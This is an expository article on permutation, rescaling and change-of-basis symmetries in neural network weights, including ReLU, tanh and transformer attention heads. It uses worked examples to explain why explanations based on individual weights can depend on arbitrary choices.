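# Permutation symmetry, mode connectivity and the interpretation of individual neural network weights

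## What the weights of a neural network are

A neural network is a function built from many simple numerical units, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine which function it is. Training sets the weights automatically, and in a language model with billions of them, nobody can tell at a glance what the model has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, often by using the weights to trace which units feed into which and how strongly.

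Two properties of neural networks are relevant to whether their individual weights can be interpreted. Permutation symmetry means that reordering the units of a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Mode connectivity means that networks trained from different random weights can often be joined by a path of weight values along which performance stays good.

### Neurons, layers and training

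A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. A very common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs. If the rows of a matrix $W$ hold the weights of the neurons, the layer as a whole computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, with ReLU acting on each coordinate separately. A second matrix $V$ then combines the neurons' outputs, which gives the network

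$$f(x) = V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) = \sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x).$$

Here $w_i$, the $i$-th row of $W$, contains the incoming weights of neuron $i$, and $v_i$, the $i$-th column of $V$, contains its outgoing weights. The neurons in the middle form a hidden layer, and deeper networks stack several. (Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each sum. An extra input that always equals one does the same job, so the formulas here leave biases out.)

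The smallest useful example has one input, two neurons and one output. Give the neurons incoming weights $(1, -1)$ and outgoing weights $(1, 1)$, so that

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

For $x = 3$ the two sums are $3$ and $-3$. ReLU turns them into $3$ and $0$, and the output is $3$. For $x = -3$ the sums are $-3$ and $3$, ReLU gives $0$ and $3$, and the output is again $3$. The first neuron is nonzero only for positive inputs and the second only for negative ones, so the network computes the absolute value $|x|$ exactly for every $x$. The network is small enough that a reader can check any general claim about weights on it by hand.

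Real networks get their weights from training, which adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over a text. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (its rate of change with respect to each weight) and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ is the loss on the batch and $\eta$ is a small step size.

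Suppose the $|x|$ network is correct except that the first neuron's outgoing weight is $1.5$ instead of $1$. On $x = 3$ the network outputs $4.5$, and the squared error is $(4.5 - 3)^2 = 2.25$. The gradient is $9$ for the first neuron's outgoing weight and $13.5$ for its incoming weight. It is zero for both weights of the second neuron, whose output on this input is zero. With $\eta = 0.01$, one step reduces the outgoing weight to $1.41$ and also reduces the incoming weight, which was already correct, from $1$ to $0.865$. The output falls to about $3.66$.

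A random-number generator sets the weights before the first training step and also shuffles the training data. The random seed is the number that starts the generator, so two runs with the same code and data but different seeds begin with different weights and process the examples in a different order. *PolyPythias* (2025) studies the effect of the seed by adding 45 training runs to an existing suite of language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It analysed task performance, internal representations and training dynamics, and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This stability in what the models do and how training proceeds gives no reason to expect the thousandth weight of one run to resemble the thousandth weight of another.

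### Weight space and the loss landscape

Geometry makes it easier to compare two sets of weights. Jacobson (2024), in *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry*, flattens each weight matrix into a column and stacks the columns into one vector. A network with $D$ weights is then a point in a $D$-dimensional space, called weight space or parameter space. The $|x|$ network is the point $(1, -1, 1, 1)$ in four dimensions. Networks with the same architecture are points in the same space, so one can measure the distance between two of them or draw a line from one to the other. Every point on that line is also a network, though it may perform poorly.

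The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines the loss landscape as the graph of the loss function over the parameter space. The loss is the height of this surface at each point, and training moves downhill on it. For example, take the $|x|$ network and let the loss be the mean squared error on the inputs $3$ and $-3$. If we vary the first neuron's outgoing weight $v_1$ and hold the other three weights fixed, the loss is $4.5\,(v_1 - 1)^2$, a parabola with its minimum at $v_1 = 1$.

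Pictures of loss landscapes usually show mountains and valleys over a plane. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu et al., 2017) developed a widely used way of making them, with a normalization step that makes curvature comparable across plots. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the general method, which is to choose two random directions in weight space, compute the loss at points on the plane they span, and plot it as height. It also warns that one can keep choosing new directions until the picture looks nice. Moreover, a plane is a very thin slice of a space with millions of dimensions, so two valleys separated by a ridge in the picture may be connected by a level route that leaves the plane.

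### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and their weights have more structure than $V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a description of the subsequent computation that much interpretability work has adopted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it as input, and "writes" to the stream by adding its output. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An MLP layer is the network described on the previous pages, often with a smoother activation function in place of ReLU. After the last layer,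 an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

Attention layers are the only place where information passes from one token position to another. Each consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$, a vector of length $d$, and let $d_h$ be the smaller dimension inside the head. The query matrix $W_Q$, the key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$ each map the stream down to $d_h$ numbers:

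$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The head scores each pair of positions $(i, j)$ by $q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) converts the scores for position $i$ into positive proportions $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors in these proportions, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to $d$ numbers. The head adds the result, $W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, to the stream at position $i$. In a typical language model, $j$ runs only over position $i$ and the positions before it. People often call the $a_{ij}$ "attention weights", but they change with the text and are not weights in the sense used here.

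Queries and keys affect the output only through their product, which contains the query and key matrices as $W_Q^\top W_K$. The value and output matrices likewise combine as $W_O W_V$. Researchers call these combinations the QK and OV circuits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats vectors as rows, so it writes the QK product as $W_Q W_K^\top$.

A normalization layer between the residual stream and the layers rescales a vector to a standard size before the next matrix multiplies it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, the gain. RMSNorm, a simpler version, skips the subtraction. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis, on the grounds that one can merge it into the neighbouring weights up to a scaling factor that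 varies with the input.

### Explaining a model by its weights

A weight-level explanation is a claim about what a model computes, based on the values of particular weights or on scores derived from them. Such explanations are attractive because a network's activations change with the input but its weights do not, so an account of the weights would cover inputs that nobody has tested. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares understanding a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the assembly instructions.

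The most direct explanation of this kind treats a large weight as a strong connection. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In* that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights," and gave an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons are curve detectors, which respond to curved edges at one orientation. The researchers examined a 5×5 grid of weights connecting an early, cruder curve detector to a later one. When the early neuron is active at a given place in the image, it excites the later neuron if the weight for that place is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The strong positive weights lay in the shape of a curve, so the later neuron was adding up evidence for a curve along its length.

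Besides examining the weights, the researchers checked which photographs and synthetic curves activated the neurons, and they set weights by hand to build a replacement detector that behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were another obstacle. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five different things, the single weight between them represents 25 connections.

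Later work tries to make weights easier to interpret by training models in which most weights are exactly zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the subnetworks needed for simple tasks are roughly 16 times smaller in such models than in ordinary "dense" models with comparable loss. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a weight as interpretable if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered most of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered little, and both results held on new text. Of the nonzero MLP weights they sampled, 15% and 9.6% passed in two sparse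 models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

A weight's magnitude is also only weak evidence of its importance by itself. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer through its virtual weights, which are products of weight matrices that give the direct effect of one component on another. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token, a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Across the model, weights that lower the loss and weights that raise it occur at every magnitude. In other cases, however, the largest weights were the useful ones.

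Other weight-level explanations use gradients. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes the practice of ranking attention heads by gradient magnitude. This involves computing the gradient of the loss with respect to, say, a head's query matrix, taking the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and treating heads with larger values as more important. Engineers use these rankings to decide which heads to delete, reasoning that the model must depend on a head if small changes to its weights alter the loss a great deal.

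An older score resembles this one but differentiates with respect to something else. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the whole output of head $h$ by a switch $\xi_h$, equal to one in normal operation, and measured how sensitive the loss was to the switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|.$$

They could delete 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in the language model BERT with no noticeable harm, removing the lowest-scoring heads first. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses essentially the same score. The switch acts on a head's output, whereas Kim's audits concern gradients with respect to the entries of the weight matrices.

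All of this work starts from the particular weights that training happened to produce. Yet as Zhao and colleagues point out, a network's function does not in general determine its weights. Reversing the order of the neurons in the $|x|$ network changes its incoming weights to $(-1, 1)$. The network still computes $|x|$, but the statement "the first neuron handles positive inputs" is no longer true. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty, makes the general point that a quantity that changes while the function stays the same is a property of the chosen weights, not of the function the network has learned. This leaves the question of which facts about the weights are also facts about the model.

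## Reordering and rescaling neurons without changing the function

A parameter symmetry is a transformation of a network's weights that leaves its output unchanged for every input. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $g$ for the transformation, the requirement is

$$f(g \cdot \theta,\, x) = f(\theta, x) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and all } x.$$

Applying two parameter symmetries in succession gives another, and each has an inverse, so they form a mathematical group. The orbit of $\theta$ under a group $G$ of such symmetries is the set of all weight settings they can reach from $\theta$, $\{g \cdot \theta : g \in G\}$. Every network on an orbit computes the same function.

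Two networks that compute the same function may not be related by any known symmetry. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues use "fiber" for the set of all weight settings that compute a given function, and call a group of symmetries complete if every fiber is a single orbit.

### Permutation symmetry

Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = V\sigma(Wx + b)$, where $b$ holds the biases and $\sigma$ is the activation function. A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by $P$ reorders its entries, and multiplying by the transpose $P^\top$ restores the original order, so $P^\top P = I$. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, derive the symmetry by inserting this product after the activation function:

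$$
\begin{aligned}
V\sigma(Wx + b) &= V P^\top P\,\sigma(Wx + b) \\
&= V P^\top \sigma\big(P(Wx + b)\big) \\
&= (V P^\top)\,\sigma\big((PW)x + Pb\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is a network of the same shape with $PW$ in place of $W$, $Pb$ in place of $b$ and $VP^\top$ in place of $V$. The permutation reorders the rows of $W$, the entries of $b$ and the columns of $V$ in the same way, so each neuron keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and only its position in the list changes.

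Only the step from the first line to the second depends on $\sigma$. It needs $P\sigma(z) = \sigma(Pz)$, which holds because $\sigma$ applies the same function to each entry separately, so reordering the entries before or after gives the same result. Most other matrices do not commute with $\sigma$. For example, let $M$ be a quarter turn of the plane, which sends $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(-z_2, z_1)$, and let $z = (1, -1)$. Then $M\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (0, 1)$ but $\mathrm{ReLU}(Mz) = (1, 1)$. A hidden ReLU layer therefore permits reordering but not rotation, although some internal spaces of a transformer do permit rotation.

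A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings, which is 2 for two neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. The layers are independent, so their counts multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues put the total at about $10^{3498}$ for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, an image classifier, against an upper estimate of $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. (Since $512!$ is about $10^{1166.5}$, the first figure should be nearer $10^{3499.6}$. The published one is what you get by rounding the exponent down before tripling it.)

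They also point out that only the random seed determines which of these copies a training run reaches. A neuron's index is therefore an arbitrary label, but an explanation that identifies a neuron by what activates it still applies after the neurons are reordered.

### Rescaling and sign flips

Permutation works for any elementwise activation function. Particular functions add symmetries of their own. For ReLU and any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and so for a single neuron

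$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w \cdot x + c\,b) = \frac{v}{c}\,c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b).$$

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ changes nothing downstream. This is the scaling symmetry. Each neuron can have its own $c$, but $c$ must be positive, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$ while $-\mathrm{ReLU}(3) = -3$.

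The condition $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ forces $\sigma$ to consist of two straight pieces that meet at zero, as in ReLU and "leaky" ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. The only smooth functions that satisfy it are linear, so transformers with a smooth nonlinear activation in their MLP layers have the permutation symmetry of those layers but not this exact rescaling symmetry. The survey by Zhao and colleagues also covers functions with $\sigma(cz) = c^\alpha \sigma(z)$, for which one divides the outgoing weights by $c^\alpha$. For a squared ReLU, this means dividing by $c^2$.

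For $\tanh$, an S-shaped curve from $-1$ to $1$ that was standard in early networks, the counterpart to rescaling is discrete. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the network's function unchanged. With $n$ neurons, the $2^n$ choices of sign and $n!$ orderings give $2^n\,n!$ copies, or about 3.7 billion for ten neurons.

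For example, the $|x|$ network from the previous section has incoming weights $(1, -1)$ and outgoing weights $(1, 1)$. Rescaling the first neuron by $c = 10$ gives incoming weights $(10, -1)$ and outgoing weights $(0.1, 1)$. For $x = 3$, the first neuron now outputs $30$, so the network outputs $0.1 \times 30 = 3$, as before. For $x = -3$, only the second neuron is active, and the output is again $3$. Swapping the two neurons as well gives incoming weights $(-1, 10)$ and outgoing weights $(1, 0.1)$, and the network still computes $|x|$.

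An observer who judged neurons by the size of their incoming weights would conclude that the first neuron matters ten times as much as the second in one version, and equally in the other. The sign of each weight is more reliable, because positive rescaling cannot change it. The product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight is more reliable still, and is $1$ for the first neuron in both versions. In a tanh network, the magnitudes are stable instead and the signs are arbitrary.

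The orbit of the $|x|$ network consists of the settings with incoming weights $(c_1, -c_2)$ and outgoing weights $(1/c_1, 1/c_2)$ for positive $c_1$ and $c_2$, together with the same settings with the two neurons swapped. These form two separate curved sheets in the four-dimensional weight space. The weights can move anywhere within a sheet without changing the function, but to cross to the other sheet, the first neuron's incoming weight would have to pass through zero, where the network no longer computes $|x|$. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) suggests, as a hunch, that equivalent weights in general form many copies of one continuous set, and this orbit has that form, with two copies.

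The orbit of a tanh network contains only isolated points. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, observed that the copies of an optimal weight vector all lie on one sphere, because reordering and sign flips don't change the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling does change the sum, which is $4$ for the original $|x|$ network and $102.01$ for the version with a weight of $10$.

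### Uniqueness theorems for tanh networks

Hecht-Nielsen described the permutation symmetry in 1990 and asked whether transformations of this kind are the only ones that leave a network's function unchanged. His paper left the question open, but it constructed a cone in weight space that contains a reordered copy of every weight vector, so a search for good weights could in principle stay inside the cone.

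Sussmann gave the first full answer in 1992, for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, restate his conditions. Write the network as $\sum_i v_i \tanh(w_i \cdot x + b_i) + s$, where $s$ is an output bias. The network is irreducible if

- no neuron has incoming weights $w_i$ that are all zero,
- no neuron has outgoing weights $v_i$ that are all zero, and
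- no two neurons satisfy $(w_i, b_i) = \pm(w_j, b_j)$.

If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden neurons, and some combination of reordering and sign flips turns one into the other. The fiber of such a network, among networks of its own size, is therefore a single orbit of exactly $2^n\,n!$ points. The conditions fail only on a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy them with probability one.

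Sussmann's theorem assumes that two networks are exactly equal as functions. Bioli and colleagues address approximate equality by showing that if a sequence of networks with $n$ neurons converges, as functions, to an irreducible network with $n$ neurons, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. Combined with uniqueness, this means that the weights approach the limit's orbit. The result gives no estimate of how close the functions must be before the weights are close to that orbit.

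For deeper tanh networks, Chen and colleagues proved that exchanging and negating neurons generates all analytic symmetries (those given locally by convergent power series), as *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) reports. The theorem concerns transformations of the whole weight space, so particular weight settings may have extra equivalents. Fefferman and Markel compared networks directly in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993). They showed that two networks with the same output differ only by reordering and sign flips if both meet three conditions: all weights and biases are nonzero, no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron never equals a fraction with a small denominator (the bound on the denominator grows with the width of the layer).

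Other work allows a wider choice of activation function. *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks* (Kurková and Kainen, 1994) characterizes which weight vectors give the same function in networks with one hidden layer and a quite general activation. These theorems do not cover transformers, and they all exclude some exceptional weights.

### Duplicate and idle neurons

Each of Sussmann's conditions rules out a specific kind of redundancy. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If its incoming weights are zero, it outputs a constant, which one can trade against the output bias. And if two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters:

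$$v_1 \tanh(w \cdot x + b) + v_2 \tanh(w \cdot x + b) = (v_1 + v_2)\tanh(w \cdot x + b).$$

Adding any amount to $v_1$ and subtracting it from $v_2$ does not change the network's function, so either weight can be arbitrarily large.

Idle neurons also connect copies that were previously separate. For example, the first two neurons of the $|x|$ network can swap places if the network has a third neuron with incoming and outgoing weight zero. The third neuron's incoming weight is changed to $1$, which has no effect, and the first neuron's outgoing weight is gradually transferred to it. The first neuron is now idle, so its incoming weight can move from $1$ to $-1$, and the second neuron's outgoing weight can be transferred to it. The second neuron is then idle, so its incoming weight can move from $-1$ to $1$, and the third neuron's outgoing weight can be transferred to it. The network computes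 $|x|$ throughout. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, Şimşek and co-workers proved in 2021 that one extra neuron per layer is enough to join all the reordered copies of a minimal tanh network into one connected set.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Petzka and co-workers showed in 2020 that permutation and scaling are the whole list unless two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. A one-line example shows what can go wrong in the excluded case. For every number $t$,

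$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - x) + t.$$

The two neurons both switch at $x = t$, and their bends cancel. Changing $t$ and adjusting the output bias to match leaves the function the same. Rescaling cannot produce this change, because it never moves the point where a neuron switches.

With more hidden layers the exceptions stop being rare. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term hidden symmetry for any symmetry beyond permutation and scaling, and describe four ways in which one can arise:

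- A neuron in a later layer never activates. Its inputs are outputs of ReLU and so never negative. If its weights and bias are all negative it is always off, and small changes to them do nothing.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never active on the same input. The weight between them then has no influence on the output.
- A later neuron sets to zero a whole region in which earlier neurons had created distinctions, and thereby erases the effect of some of their weights.
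- The outputs of a layer that reach a later neuron all lie in a flat subspace, so the neuron's weights can vary in directions that these outputs never explore.

The second mechanism directly affects explanations based on individual weights. If two neurons never fire together, the weight between them could have had a different value without changing anything the network does, even if the weight is large and each neuron is strongly active on some inputs. Such a weight can look important when it isn't, and noticing this requires examining how the neurons behave on inputs as well as the weight.

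Grigsby and colleagues proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive measure has no hidden symmetries. To see how common such settings are, they estimated the functional dimension of randomly initialized networks. Functional dimension is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at many random inputs, stacked these gradients into a matrix and took its rank. If the rank reaches its theoretical maximum, there are probably no hidden symmetries. They tested 5,000 networks of each shape. With four layers of weights, 25%, 48% and 66% reached the maximum at widths 5, 10 and 15. With six layers, only 1%, 3% and 5% did. The input dimension grew with the width in these runs. When they held it at 5, increasing the width slightly reduced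 the share of networks that reached the maximum.

These percentages are rough because the networks were untrained and tiny by current standards, and the computed rank is a lower bound. But the percentages fall substantially with depth, which does not support the assumption that permutation and scaling are the only symmetries of deep ReLU networks.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives an exact test, rather than an estimate, for networks with two hidden layers whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Apart from a thin set of degenerate weights, such a network has extra equivalents in exactly three cases, which can be identified from the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. In the first, some second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it never activates. In the second, some second-layer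 neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off. In the third, every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and its other weights and its bias are negative.

The last case is new, and a small example shows how it works. For every $t \geq -1$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x + t) - 1 - t\big).$$

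Both sides equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$. The inner neuron switches at $x = 0$ on the left-hand side and at $x = -t$ on the right-hand side, but the outer neuron is off at both points, so measuring the output cannot reveal where the inner neuron switches.

Their formulas also imply that, with ten neurons in each hidden layer, between 99.0% and 99.5% of weight settings have only the permutation and scaling symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues estimated 48% for networks of the same width with one more hidden layer. Deeper networks are not only more redundant but also harder to analyse, because checking them two layers at a time is not enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which every pair of consecutive layers passes the uniqueness test but the full network fails it.

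### Agreement on every input and agreement on a dataset

Two networks can match on all the tested data without being related by a parameter symmetry. Suppose we change the second neuron's outgoing weight in the $|x|$ network from $1$ to $7$. The two versions agree on every positive input because the second neuron is off, so no dataset of positive numbers, however large, can distinguish them. But on $x = -3$, the altered network outputs $21$ instead of $3$.

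Tanh networks are more constrained by their local behavior. Bioli and colleagues note that if two of them agree on any open region of inputs, however small, they agree everywhere, because $\tanh$ is an analytic function. But a finite dataset is not an open region, so even two tanh networks that match perfectly on the data may still compute different functions.

*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network's weights can change in many ways without changing its output on a finite dataset. Suppose the dataset has $k$ inputs, a hidden layer has more than $k$ neurons, and the activations of some $k$ of those neurons on the inputs form an invertible matrix. You can then change another neuron's incoming weights however you like and keep the output on the dataset fixed by adjusting the outgoing weights of the $k$ neurons. For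 each output, this means solving $k$ linear equations in $k$ weights, which always have exactly one solution because the matrix is invertible. The change is not guaranteed to preserve the output on any other inputs.

The paper's main contribution is a method that learns such transformations automatically. A neural network takes the weights and a description of a transformation and returns altered weights. Its training penalizes changes in the output, transformations that do not combine consistently, and leaving the weights unchanged. On small linear and ReLU networks, the method recovered the known symmetries. On a sigmoid network conditioned on a single input, it changed the selected weights by a median of 12% with very little effect on the output for that input, but with the same altered weights, the output changed much more on new inputs.

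The authors also applied it to one MLP layer of Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, using a fixed text of 16 tokens. The learned weight changes altered the model's logits on that text about 129 times less than random changes of similar size. However, the median change to the selected weights was only 0.069%, and the method preserves the model's behaviour only on that text. The experiment shows that a trained transformer has directions in weight space along which its behaviour on given data barely changes, but it does not establish another exact symmetry.

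Zhao and colleagues leave open how many symmetries most architectures have, whether that number changes during training, and whether it depends on symmetries in the data. Checking a statement about a transformer's weights against the known symmetries can show that it fails for some weight settings with the same function, but cannot guarantee that it holds for all of them until someone proves that transformers have no other symmetries.

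## Rotations and other changes of basis in transformers

Inside an attention head, matrices multiply each other directly, with no activation function between them to limit the symmetries to reordering and rescaling. One can change the basis between two such matrices by inserting any invertible matrix followed by its inverse, since the two cancel. Invertible matrices form a continuous family, so the equivalent weight settings do too.

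### Queries and keys

A head's score for positions $i$ and $j$ contains the query and key matrices only as a product:

$$q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j.$$

Let $A$ be any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix. Replace $W_Q$ by $A W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $A^{-\top} W_K$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Then

$$(A W_Q)^\top (A^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top A^\top A^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

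The attention scores stay the same, and so do the weights the softmax computes from them. Any query and key biases must be multiplied by the same factors as their matrices.

For example, let $d = d_h = 2$ and let both matrices be the identity, so that the score of two vectors is their ordinary dot product. Now rotate both by 45 degrees:

$$W_Q = W_K = R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.707 & -0.707 \\ 0.707 & 0.707 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_Q^\top W_K = R^\top R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

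The rotation changes all eight entries but leaves the product unchanged, so the head attends to the same tokens. Before the rotation, half the weights were zero, and the first query coordinate depended only on the first coordinate of the residual stream. Afterwards, no weight is zero, and each query coordinate depends on both coordinates of the residual stream.

Both matrices received the same factor here because a rotation is its own inverse transpose. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) always applies the same matrix to both sides, so it lists only orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) as query-key symmetries. If the two sides can receive different factors, any invertible matrix works for one side as long as the other receives its inverse transpose. The simplest case is to multiply $W_Q$ by a number $c$ and divide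 $W_K$ by $c$, which also changes the sizes of their gradients.

The matrix $A$ has $d_h^2$ free entries. With $d = 768$ and $d_h = 64$, one head's query and key matrices together contain 98,304 numbers, and 4,096 of their degrees of freedom have no effect on the scores.

### Values and outputs

The value and output matrices have the same kind of symmetry. They affect the head's output only through the product $W_O W_V$, which is unchanged if we replace $W_V$ by $B W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O B^{-1}$ for any invertible $B$. The individual coordinates of a value vector are therefore as arbitrary as those of a query. We can choose $B$ independently of $A$, the matrix used for the queries and keys.

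*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem that a single attention layer has no further symmetries if all its weight matrices have full rank $d_h$ and no two of its heads have the same query-key product. If two layers meet these conditions and compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and some reordering of the heads combined with changes of basis inside them turns one layer into the other. The conditions hold for almost all weights. When two heads do have the same query-key product, they attend identically, so only the sum of their value-output products matters, just as only the sum of the outgoing weights matters for two duplicate neurons.

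The theorem treats one layer as a function of its input. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries for a deep network, where changes in one layer can cancel changes in another.

### What each design choice permits

Attention needs a way to represent token order. Older models such as GPT-2 add a position vector to each embedding. This only shifts the attention layer's input, so the full query-key symmetry remains.

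Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which many recent language models use, restrict it. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes

$$x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j,$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends only on the distance between the tokens. It now stands between the two weight matrices, so $A$ cancels only if $A^\top R_\tau A^{-\top} = R_\tau$ for every distance $\tau$. In other words, $A^\top$ must commute with all these rotations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive what is left when the speeds are all different: $A$ may rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately, but may not mix pairs or stretch a pair unevenly.

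The 45-degree rotation from the example therefore survives. An uneven stretch does not. Take $W_Q = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $W_K = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 1)$, whose product is again the identity. At a distance where RoPE makes a quarter turn, the original head and the stretched one give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

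The heads agree when a token attends to itself and disagree at this distance.

For $d_h = 128$, RoPE reduces the query-key freedom from 16,384 dimensions to 128. RoPE acts only on queries and keys, so the value-output symmetry keeps its full size. Tran and colleagues proved that, under conditions similar to those above, a RoPE attention layer has no symmetries beyond these two kinds and the reordering of heads. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that looks for bases in which a model is easier to store in few bits, uses the value-output rotations but ignores the query-key ones as too few to help.

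Other common components have symmetries of their own:

- **Several heads.** The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so heads can change places if each takes its four matrices along. A layer with 12 heads has 479 million orderings.
- **Grouped-query attention.** Several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory. A change of basis in the shared key matrix now requires the matching change in every query matrix of the group, and a change in the shared value matrix requires one in every output matrix. There is one free choice per group instead of one per head.
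- **SwiGLU.** In many recent MLP layers, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers: a "gate", which passes through a smooth activation function, and an "up" value, which does not. As Kim notes, one can multiply a unit's up weights by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. Smooth activations rule out the ReLU kind of rescaling, but this one bypasses the activation. Since the up branch is linear, $c$ can even be negative, so the signs of the up weights are arbitrary while those of the gate weights are not.
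- **Low-rank adapters.** A popular way to fine-tune a model, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix and adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to it. For any invertible $G$ of the right size, $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ have the same product, so "the third component of the adapter" has no fixed meaning.
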